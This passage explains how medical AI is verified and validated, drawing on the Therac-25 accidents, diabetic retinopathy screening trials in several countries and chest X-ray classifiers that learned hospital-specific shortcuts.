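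Two of the Therac-25 radiation overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets. The software failed to register the change, so the screen showed the corrected treatment while the machine used inconsistent settings. The first patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so the display indicated an underdose and the operator pressed the key to continue. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them how fast they had to type.

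The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The software checked the position of the machine's turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. A setup routine added one to this variable each time it ran, but a single byte stored it and could hold only the values 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" exactly when the variable was zero, so the machine skipped the check.

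Random testing could easily have missed this fault. Even if each attempt had a 1 in 256 chance of triggering it, testers would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the rule of three. A programmer reviewing the code might have found it by asking what happens when the counter reaches its limit. AECL fixed it by setting the counter to a nonzero constant. To catch the Tyler fault, a test plan would have had to include rapid editing at every stage of setup. AECL told the FDA that it had no single test plan for the software, and its 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors.

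Ed Miller of the FDA concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator's precise timing, so designers had to prevent catastrophic results when software failed. The Therac-20, an older machine, also contained the Tyler fault, but it had independent protective circuits. When students in Chicago edited treatments in unusual ways, the machine's fuses blew and the beam did not turn on. A diagnostic program can also have independent protection, such as a separate count of unreviewed alerts.

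### Verifying a learned model

A diagnostic AI system usually consists of a trained model and ordinary software that prepares its inputs and delivers its outputs. Verification can cover most of this. Durán and Formanek say verification includes the correctness of a program's input and output data and its behaviour on specific hardware, in a specified software environment.

1. Check the inputs. Laboratories report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in mg/dL or µmol/L, and the µmol/L figure is about 88 times larger. With images, the software may resize the scan, rescale its brightness or reverse black and white. Testers can put a known file through these steps and compare the numbers that reach the model with those that reached it in development.

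2. Confirm which version is running. The model's learned numbers, the code that prepares its inputs and the decision threshold all need to match the versions that researchers validated. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, will reveal almost any change. AECL had not planned to test whether it had copied its revised software exactly, and the FDA insisted that it do so.

3. Compare outputs. Developers run a fixed set of cases on their own computers, and the hospital runs the same cases on its installation. The results may not match to the last decimal place, because computers round numbers and can perform calculations in different orders. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tolerate differences of up to 0.0001 when they check certain results. A hospital could adopt a similar tolerance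 but should look separately at cases near the threshold. Outputs of 0.10003 and 0.09998 are almost identical, yet with a 10% threshold they lead to different treatment.

4. Follow the result to a person. Testers need to confirm that it reaches the right patient's record and that an urgent alert reaches someone who can act on it.

5. Remove data and see what happens. A missing blood result might cause the program to stop, issue a warning, estimate the value or treat it as zero. Designers should have specified which. The Therac-25 had a dangerous version of this problem: if an operator entered a dose below a preset value, the software substituted another value without telling anyone.

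The tests also need repeating after every change, including changes to settings. The FDA similarly demanded that AECL rigorously test its software after each modification, so that a repair would not introduce a new danger.

### Why verification stops at the model

All five checks have a known right answer. A programmer can work out a QRISK2 score independently, and a tester knows which queue an alert should enter. For the central task of a chest X-ray classifier, however, nobody can write down the right answer in advance for every possible image. A textbook may describe pneumonia as a patch of increased density in the lung, but some tumours and areas of collapsed lung also fit that description. Developers train a model largely because radiologists cannot turn their judgement into a complete rule about pixels.

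Developers can verify that the software performs the training procedure correctly and that the trained model does its arithmetic correctly. Neither check shows whether the model is a good test for pneumonia, which is a question for validation.

Part of the problem is knowing which inputs matter. In *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors*, Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues (2025) compare learned models with models built from established knowledge, such as the equations of physics. Scientists assume that the inputs to a knowledge-based model are necessary and sufficient to predict the result, so similar inputs should give similar results in another hospital. They can't assume this of a learned model, because something nobody measured may also affect the outcome. Viceconti and colleagues therefore consider a learned model credible only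 for the test sets used to validate it, and recommend retesting it periodically. They discuss only models that predict continuous quantities, but the argument seems at least as strong for a classifier that reads images.

Durán and Formanek think verification applies to learned models too, and suggest treating the error that remains after training as a counterpart to the numerical error in a physical simulation. The analogy is imperfect because a small numerical error means that a computer has solved the intended equations accurately, whereas a model can reach a small training error by memorising its cases, including any wrong labels. They rank verification highly because of its mathematical basis, but for an image classifier the mathematics doesn't show whether the diagnoses are correct, which is what matters most to the doctor.

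Incomplete or mistaken specifications cause trouble in conventional software too. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements errors, such as omissions, and that Therac-25 was unusual because it involved coding errors.

### What a formal proof covers

Researchers can nevertheless prove certain mathematical statements about a neural network. The best-known one concerns small changes to an input. Let *x*₀ be an image that the network assigns to class *c*, and let *f*ⱼ(*x*) be its score for class *j*. The network is robust around *x*₀ if:

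*f*꜀(*x*) > *f*ⱼ(*x*) for every other class *j* and every image *x* in which no pixel differs from *x*₀ by more than ε

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the proof covers every image that can be made by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.01, which no finite number of tests could cover.

One common method calculates the range of values each part of the network could take for a given set of inputs. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value lies between 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) = −0.1 and 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) = 0.9. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, which gives a range of 0 to 0.9. A verification program carries such ranges through to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pneumonia" is still above the highest possible score for "healthy", the program has proved that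 the network scores "pneumonia" higher for every input in the set.

Often the ranges are too wide to give an answer. The program can then split the problem in two, treating a neuron's value as negative in one half and positive in the other, and recalculate. With 30 neurons whose signs are undecided, this could produce 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, avoids many of them by calculating narrower ranges and discarding groups of combinations at once.

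Even so, Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". In their competition, each proof covers one property of one network, typically for a single image and value of ε, and the time limits for a whole set of problems can total at most six hours. The 2025 event had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams entered in 2026. The 2026 problems included some larger image networks, but also CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. A chest X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a thousand times as many pixels. The proofs also generally assume exact arithmetic, but hospital computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold for the installed software.

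Faster programs would not remove the main limitation for medicine, which is that the property concerns whether the output stays the same, not whether it is right. A program that called every X-ray healthy would satisfy it for every image and any ε. A small ε also does not cover the differences that doctors worry about. If a patient stands slightly to one side, the edges of the ribs fall on different pixels, and many values change by far more than 0.01. Another scanner or a larger patient may change the whole image. An ε big enough to include such differences would also permit changes that erase a faint tumour, in which case the output should change.

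Formal proof may be more useful for models that work from a short list of medical facts. VNN-LIB 2.0, the language that the 2026 competition introduced for stating properties, can describe several networks together. Developers could use it to check whether an updated model ever differs from its predecessor by more than a set amount, or whether adding a diagnosis can ever lower a patient's predicted risk. The second check would have exposed the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, but only if someone had thought to run it for asthma. An equivalent property is much harder to state for a model that reads X-rays, because its inputs are pixels and no pixel stands for a diagnosis.

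## Diabetic eye screening: from test images to clinics

Validation is needed to show whether an image classifier's diagnoses are right, because verification cannot. Researchers have validated software for diabetic retinopathy many times, first on stored photographs and later in clinics and large public programmes.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Specialists grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina, a condition called macular oedema. About half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), but laser treatment or injections greatly reduce the risk. Doctors therefore recommend regular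 eye examinations for people with diabetes, but fewer than half of American patients keep to the schedule. A program that could read a retinal photograph on the spot would let an ordinary clinic do the screening.

### Stored photographs

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google published the study that drew wide attention to using AI to screen for diabetic eye disease. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, reports that they trained a neural network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by ophthalmologists. They tested it on stored photographs from 4,997 patients in the United States and 874 in France. The network was meant to detect "referable" retinopathy, which usually means moderate or worse disease, or macular oedema.

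At one threshold, the system detected 90.3% of the referable cases in the American photographs and correctly cleared 98.1% of the rest. At a more cautious threshold, it detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. The French results at that threshold were similar, at 96.1% and 93.9%.

In this kind of test, called retrospective validation, researchers run the program on records that already exist. It is cheap and can include thousands of patients, and other researchers can repeat it with a rival program. The test on the French photographs was also external, because the developers had taken their training images from elsewhere. But because the photographs already existed, the study could not show what would happen when a busy nurse took new ones, and no patient's care depended on the result.

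A diagnostic system can perform much worse in a clinic than on stored photographs. IDx-DR, an American system, had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, but an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 87% in a clinical trial. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, offer several explanations. Clinic staff took poorer photographs than professionals would have, and the trial enrolled a less selected group of patients. The reference standard was also stricter. In the laboratory study, experts graded the same photographs as the program, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the trial, experts graded stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina.

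So part of the fall probably came from a better reference standard rather than worse performance. In a Dutch study described in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, another review, the sensitivity of IDx-DR also depended on the grading standard, ranging from 79% to 91%.

### The IDx-DR trial

The trial was prospective, meaning the researchers fixed the software, the threshold and the main analysis before collecting the results. At ten American primary-care sites between January and July 2017, they enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training.

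A certified photographer then took a separate set of images of each patient. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded these by majority vote without seeing the program's output. IDx, which sells the system, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 people. According to the reading centre, 198 of them had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173. It cleared 556 of the other 621. These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published headline figures are 87.2% and 90.7%, because they come from a statistical model that corrects specificity for a change in recruitment. Partway through, the researchers began to look for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough disease.

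With only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could be several points higher or lower. A simple 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* observed in *n* people is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For sensitivity, this gives 0.874 ± 1.96 × √(0.874 × 0.126 / 198), or 0.874 ± 0.046. That is about 83% to 92%, close to the published interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. The same calculation for specificity gives about 87% to 92%, a narrower range because more people did not have the disease than had it.

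Abràmoff and colleagues report the sensitivity as "87.2% (>85%)". The 85% was a preset endpoint, the value they hoped the system would reach, and the equivalent for specificity was 82.5%. The point estimates exceeded both, but the trial did not establish a sensitivity above 85%, because the interval extends well below that. The trial was designed to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%, and the results rejected both quite comfortably.

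Whether 87% is good enough depends on the alternative. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, judged against the same grading scale. IDx-DR was more sensitive to sight-threatening retinopathy, flagging 37 of the 38 people who had it. These results helped persuade the FDA to authorise it in 2018 as the first diagnostic AI system that could work without a clinician also interpreting the image.

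Even this reference standard missed some cases. The researchers also scanned each retina with optical coherence tomography, which measures its thickness. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the readers had identified only six of them from the photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, though it may have been responding to other signs of disease in some of them.

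### Photographs that nobody can grade

Some photographs are too dark or blurred to read, and how researchers count them can change a system's reported sensitivity by several points. Suppose 100 eyes have retinopathy, ten of the photographs are unusable, and the program flags 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 81/90 = 90% if the researchers exclude the ten, but 81/100 = 81% if they count them as missed. If the clinic refers every patient with an unusable photograph, specialists will see 91 of the 100 eyes, along with any healthy eyes whose photographs were unusable.

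IDx-DR returned a result for 819 of the 852 people with a complete reference grading, or 96.1%. To reach that rate, staff had to dilate the pupils of nearly a quarter of patients with eye drops, and some patients needed several attempts. Of the 33 people without a usable photograph, ten had more than mild retinopathy. The published accuracy figures exclude all 33, but readers can use the trial's counts to recalculate accuracy with them included.

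| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173 / 198 = 87% | 556 / 621 = 90% |
| Refer them all | 183 / 208 = 88% | 556 / 644 = 86% |
| Send them home as healthy | 173 / 208 = 83% | 579 / 644 = 90% |

The differences are small here because few photographs failed. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the reading centre. As a worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the program had been wrong about all of them, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%.

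Human graders have the same difficulty. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, doctors read images from a hand-held camera. When the researchers counted unusable images as positive, one doctor's specificity was 70.4% for undilated pupils and 89.2% for pupils dilated with eye drops.

Leaving out unusable photographs can make accuracy figures misleading, because the patients they come from are not a random selection. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the people whom the researchers could not analyse had a cloudy lens or one that could not be assessed, compared with 10% of the rest. In Scotland's national programme, people with unusable images had an average age of 72. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 of them to their next screening, where 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% still had no usable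 image. An accuracy figure for usable photographs therefore describes a group that is somewhat younger and has clearer eyes than the people who come for screening.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google tried its system there. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for a reading. The new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

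For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven of the clinics. They found problems that had little to do with how well the network recognised retinopathy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The system's developers had set a strict threshold for image quality to protect its accuracy.

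At first, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For some, this meant losing a day's pay or finding transport. Nurses were annoyed when they could see nothing wrong in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes retook or edited pictures to get them accepted. The system also had to upload each image over the internet. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

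The researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists looked at unusable photographs, together with the patient's records, before anyone had to travel. Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety. She also reports that when the system worked, nurses could identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner.

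A study limited to usable images would have missed almost all of these problems. Because a stricter quality threshold removes the hardest photographs, it can improve the reported accuracy while making the service worse for patients.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of a deep-learning system in 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its results in real time, and retina specialists checked every image for safety. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference standard. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was 95.4%, about the same as theirs.

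This is much stronger evidence than the 2016 study, because the patients were new and the photographs came from the clinics where the system would be used. It also gives the programme's overall referral rate, which stored images could not have provided. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, whether for retinopathy, macular oedema, unusable images or poor vision. A health service with 200 retina specialists needs this figure before it decides to screen millions of people. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all, so the full burden of referrals would be slightly higher.

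### Seven algorithms on the same photographs

Most of these studies tested a single product, and developers ran or funded many of them. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) independently compared several products in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*. They invited 23 companies to submit software, and five agreed, submitting seven algorithms in total. Google and IDx were invited but did not take part. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere.

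The researchers ran the algorithms on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 American veterans from Seattle and Atlanta. They used all the images, regardless of quality, and did not reveal which company had made which algorithm. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original graders' assessments.

The study's definitions make it unsafe to conclude from the lowest figure that one company's software missed half of all retinopathy. The veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy, even mild, and the researchers also counted an unusable photograph as a reason for referral. The original graders marked 8,465 visits for one of these reasons. In 3,861 (46%) the photographs were unusable, and in another 3,321 the patient had only mild disease. Just 15% involved moderate or worse retinopathy. An algorithm could therefore score much lower on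 sensitivity because it gave unusable photographs a clean result, which is a serious fault in a screening program but a different one from overlooking visible disease.

A smaller analysis better shows how well the algorithms recognised disease. Lee and colleagues had specialists regrade the photographs from 735 visits, and excluded unusable images when assessing the more serious grades. The veterans' own graders had caught every case of moderate or worse retinopathy. Three of the seven algorithms did significantly worse, and three others performed about as well as the human graders. One algorithm found only 74% of proliferative cases, which carry the greatest risk of blindness. So regulatory approval or clinical use elsewhere did not guarantee that a product would work for these patients.

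Results also differed between the two cities, although both hospitals belong to the same health service and used the same type of camera. Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils and had 2.5% unusable photographs, while Seattle did not dilate routinely and had 16%. Largely for this reason, 30% of visits in Seattle met the study's definition of a referral, compared with 15% in Atlanta. The algorithms' positive predictive values ranged from 42% to 63% in Seattle and from 25% to 39% in Atlanta, so either hospital would have badly misjudged how many of its alarms were correct if it had relied on the other's figures.

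### Large-scale use in India

By 2025 Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or its sister company Verily, had American ophthalmologists regrade a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so it missed none of the 146 patients who most needed one.

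Zero misses in 146 cases is reassuring, but the upper limit on the miss rate is still about 2% by the rule of three. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease. At a 2% miss rate, it would have missed roughly 450 more. The sample may also be a little easier than routine practice, because the researchers kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus.

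Image quality was still a problem. The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable. It rejected almost a third of the photographs from patients over 60. Brant and colleagues explain that the strict threshold protects diagnostic accuracy and that individual institutions could adjust it.

Results from one product in southern India do not show how other products will perform in the north. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested competing systems on 250 people with diabetes around Chandigarh, using the inexpensive type of camera that public clinics would have. One program, with a specificity of 14%, found retinopathy in 446 of 500 eyes, while the reference grader had found it in 133. An FDA-approved system was withdrawn from the study after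 an interim analysis showed low specificity. The program the researchers chose had the best overall results, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%.

They then asked the company to add disease stages, macular oedema and referral rules, which took four months. The version used in a health centre in Punjab therefore differed slightly from the one they had tested. Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy at the health centre, which cannot be right. The program flagged 124 eyes, while specialists found disease in 189, so its sensitivity could not have exceeded 66%. The published figures are consistent if someone swapped the diseased and healthy categories, in which case the program found about 65% of diseased eyes and cleared 99.6% of healthy ones. The reported sensitivity for referable disease was 79%.

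This program had the opposite problem with image quality from Google's. The graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, and cataracts caused or accompanied the problem in 21 of them, but the program rejected only four eyes. It would have seemed very convenient to a clinic because it nearly always gave an answer, even for eyes that specialists could not assess.

### After the referral

Screening prevents blindness only if patients then receive treatment. In the Punjab study, staff referred 64 people and managed to contact 28 of them a month later. Only nine had gone for further care, and five of the patients who did seek it went to places without eye services. The commonest reason for not going was the harvest. (Some of the 36 people whom staff could not reach may have gone too, so nine is a minimum.)

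Results were better in an American primary-care clinic serving a low-income population. *Diabetic retinopathy screening with automated retinal image analysis* reports that 55.4% of referred patients attended a follow-up within a year, compared with 18.7% in the past. An immediate result may have helped, because staff can explain why the appointment matters while the patient is still in the clinic. But the comparison is with earlier patients, so other changes at the clinic could explain some of the improvement.

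At these attendance rates, getting more patients to a specialist can help more than improving the system's accuracy. If a program finds 90% of cases and 55% of those patients see a specialist, about half of the people with disease get specialist care. Raising sensitivity to 95% would increase that share by less than three percentage points, while raising attendance to 75% would increase it by 18.

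There is less evidence about vision itself. According to the Croatian review, most research on AI for retinopathy measures diagnostic accuracy, not what happens to patients. The case for benefit is mainly indirect: treatment protects sight, it works best early, and the software finds people who need it. Each step is plausible, and trials of the treatments strongly support the first, but testing all three together would take a randomised trial.

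### Whether validation is ever finished

Some statisticians argue that no prediction model is ever permanently validated. Cabitza and colleagues likewise criticise developers for treating accuracy as a stable property of a model. Taken literally, the statisticians' claim seems correct. The IDx-DR trial supports a particular version of the software, used with a particular camera and threshold, for Americans with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It provides no direct evidence about how the software would perform in a hospital in Punjab, or about the next version.

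But each new hospital can draw on existing evidence. Brant and colleagues list earlier studies of Google's system, including a 2019 prospective study in India by Gulshan and colleagues, and the results are fairly consistent.

| Study of Google's system | Patients | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues, 2016 | Stored photographs, United States | Referable disease | 97.5% | 93.4% |
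| Gulshan and colleagues, 2016 | Stored photographs, France | Referable disease | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Gulshan and colleagues, 2019 | New patients, two groups in India | Moderate or worse | 88.9% and 92.1% | 92.2% and 95.2% |
| Raumviboonsuk and colleagues | New patients, Thailand | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Brant and colleagues | Routine use, India | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

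The targets differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a system that has worked in four countries with several cameras is a better bet for a fifth than one that has worked only in its developer's laboratory. There is also a medical reason to expect this. As Abràmoff and colleagues point out, the signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages, are the same in patients of every ethnicity. (A program could still rely on some other feature of the photographs, as chest X-ray classifiers have done.)

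The better products seem to remain reasonably good at recognising disease in clear photographs when they are used in new clinics. The share of usable photographs, the predictive values and the number of referrals vary much more between clinics, because they depend on each clinic's lighting, use of eye drops, patients' ages and referral rules. These three measures are the ones a hospital most needs to check for itself.

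A useful local validation would therefore use the hospital's own cameras and staff, and include patients as they arrive, with no photographs removed for poor quality. The hospital should set the threshold and the rule for unusable images beforehand. Specialists who cannot see the program's outputs should grade every patient, including those it clears, since otherwise nobody would discover the cases it missed. The hospital should test the same version of the software that it will use with patients.

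The number of patients needed depends mostly on how common the disease is. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 people with the disease. If one patient in ten has referable retinopathy, the hospital must screen nearly 1,400. Smaller studies can still be worthwhile, as when Duggal and colleagues found with only 250 people that one program flagged nearly everybody, although they could not have measured its performance on rare, severe disease.

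Checks also have to continue after the system is in use. Google's team reviewed about 400 photographs a quarter across all users of its system. At the rate in the Indian sample, 400 photographs would include about 13 severe or proliferative cases. If sensitivity for these fell from 97% to 80%, the team would expect two or three misses a quarter instead of fewer than one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the share of photographs rejected rose from 20% to 30%, the same sample would include 40 more rejections, and a clinic could spot the rise from its daily counts without a specialist grading anything.

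## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the wrong cues

The better retinopathy programs kept most of their accuracy in new clinics, but neural networks that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays have been less consistent. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) identified one reason in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on patients held back from training. The table gives the AUCs.

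| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each did significantly worse on the other institution's X-rays than on those from their own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

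The network trained on both hospitals ranked patients much better in the combined test, with an AUC of 0.931, than at either hospital separately. It could do this because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so the hospital an image came from was a good clue to the likely diagnosis.

### Why the network benefits from recognising the hospital

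Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUC is the share of pairs it gets right, counting ties as half:

AUC = P(ill person from Mount Sinai, healthy person from NIH) + ½ × P(both from the same hospital)

At the prevalences above, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. That gives 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran such a program and got 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network scored on its own patients.

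A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

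Bayes' rule shows how a network can use this information:

odds of pneumonia after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a certain shadow is five times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 5. At Mount Sinai, seeing the shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from about 0.52 to 2.6, a probability of 72%. At the NIH, it raises them from about 0.012 to 0.06, a probability of 6%. A network is trained to output probabilities that match the labels, and its predictions fit better if it multiplies the odds by about 43 whenever an image looks as if it came from Mount Sinai. Doctors also consider how common a disease is among their patients, and the adjustment is reasonable at those two hospitals, but it becomes a mistake at a third hospital that happens to use a similar scanner or token and where pneumonia is less common than at Mount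 Sinai.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
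| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A developer who had only the middle column would choose the network that did worst in Indiana.

This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison between hospitals, which had other possible explanations. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, and most of those X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the small number of cases makes that uncertain. It may therefore have learned more about pneumonia from the extra data, as well as the shortcut.

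A network built for a single hospital can also learn the wrong cues. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

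### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They took COVID-19 images from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific articles and websites, and negative images from 112,120 NIH X-rays. Almost any systematic difference between the two sources, even the style of a label on the image, could predict the diagnosis. For comparison, they built a second dataset from two Spanish collections from the same region and research team.

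DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish images to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on them also did much worse on images from the other dataset.

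The gap might also have arisen because articles tend to print X-rays with obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include infected patients with normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

They then used three methods to find out what the networks were responding to.

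- They made heatmaps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted left/right markers, arrows or the edges of the image.
- They trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. It changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The altered images reliably fooled the original classifiers.
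- They edited images by hand. When they exchanged the markers on a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The positive X-ray still scored about 99%, so the marker was not the only thing that mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that some shortcuts could work at new hospitals. Their networks could easily identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, a view often used for people too ill to stand. If COVID-19 patients are more likely to be X-rayed this way at every hospital, a network can use the view to pass an external test without recognising the disease. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

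### What the explanation tools added

DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. This conflicts with the claim by Durán and Jongsma that evidence from outside an algorithm can be enough to justify trusting it. Here, outside evidence was enough to show that doctors should not trust the networks, since an AUC of 0.70 at other hospitals is poor. But it did not show why they failed, or that shortcuts might also account for part of the 0.70.

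A defender of computational reliabilism could reply that the decisive evidence came from swapping the markers, which anyone can do to a black box by changing the input and watching the output. The swap also avoids the transparency regress in practice, because the researchers tested what the heatmaps suggested instead of trusting it. This reply seems right about justification. But the researchers tested the position of patients' shoulders because the heatmaps kept highlighting that area, and they might not have thought of it otherwise. Transparency may be unnecessary in principle, but a developer who doesn't use explanation tools will probably find fewer faults.

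Heatmaps can miss shortcuts too, because they show where a network responds but not what it responds to. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers designed to detect differences in one property, such as sharpness or contrast. They detected differences in both sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither difference in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Because sharpness affects the whole image, a network that relied on it could produce a reassuring heatmap centred on the lungs.

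### The review of COVID-19 models

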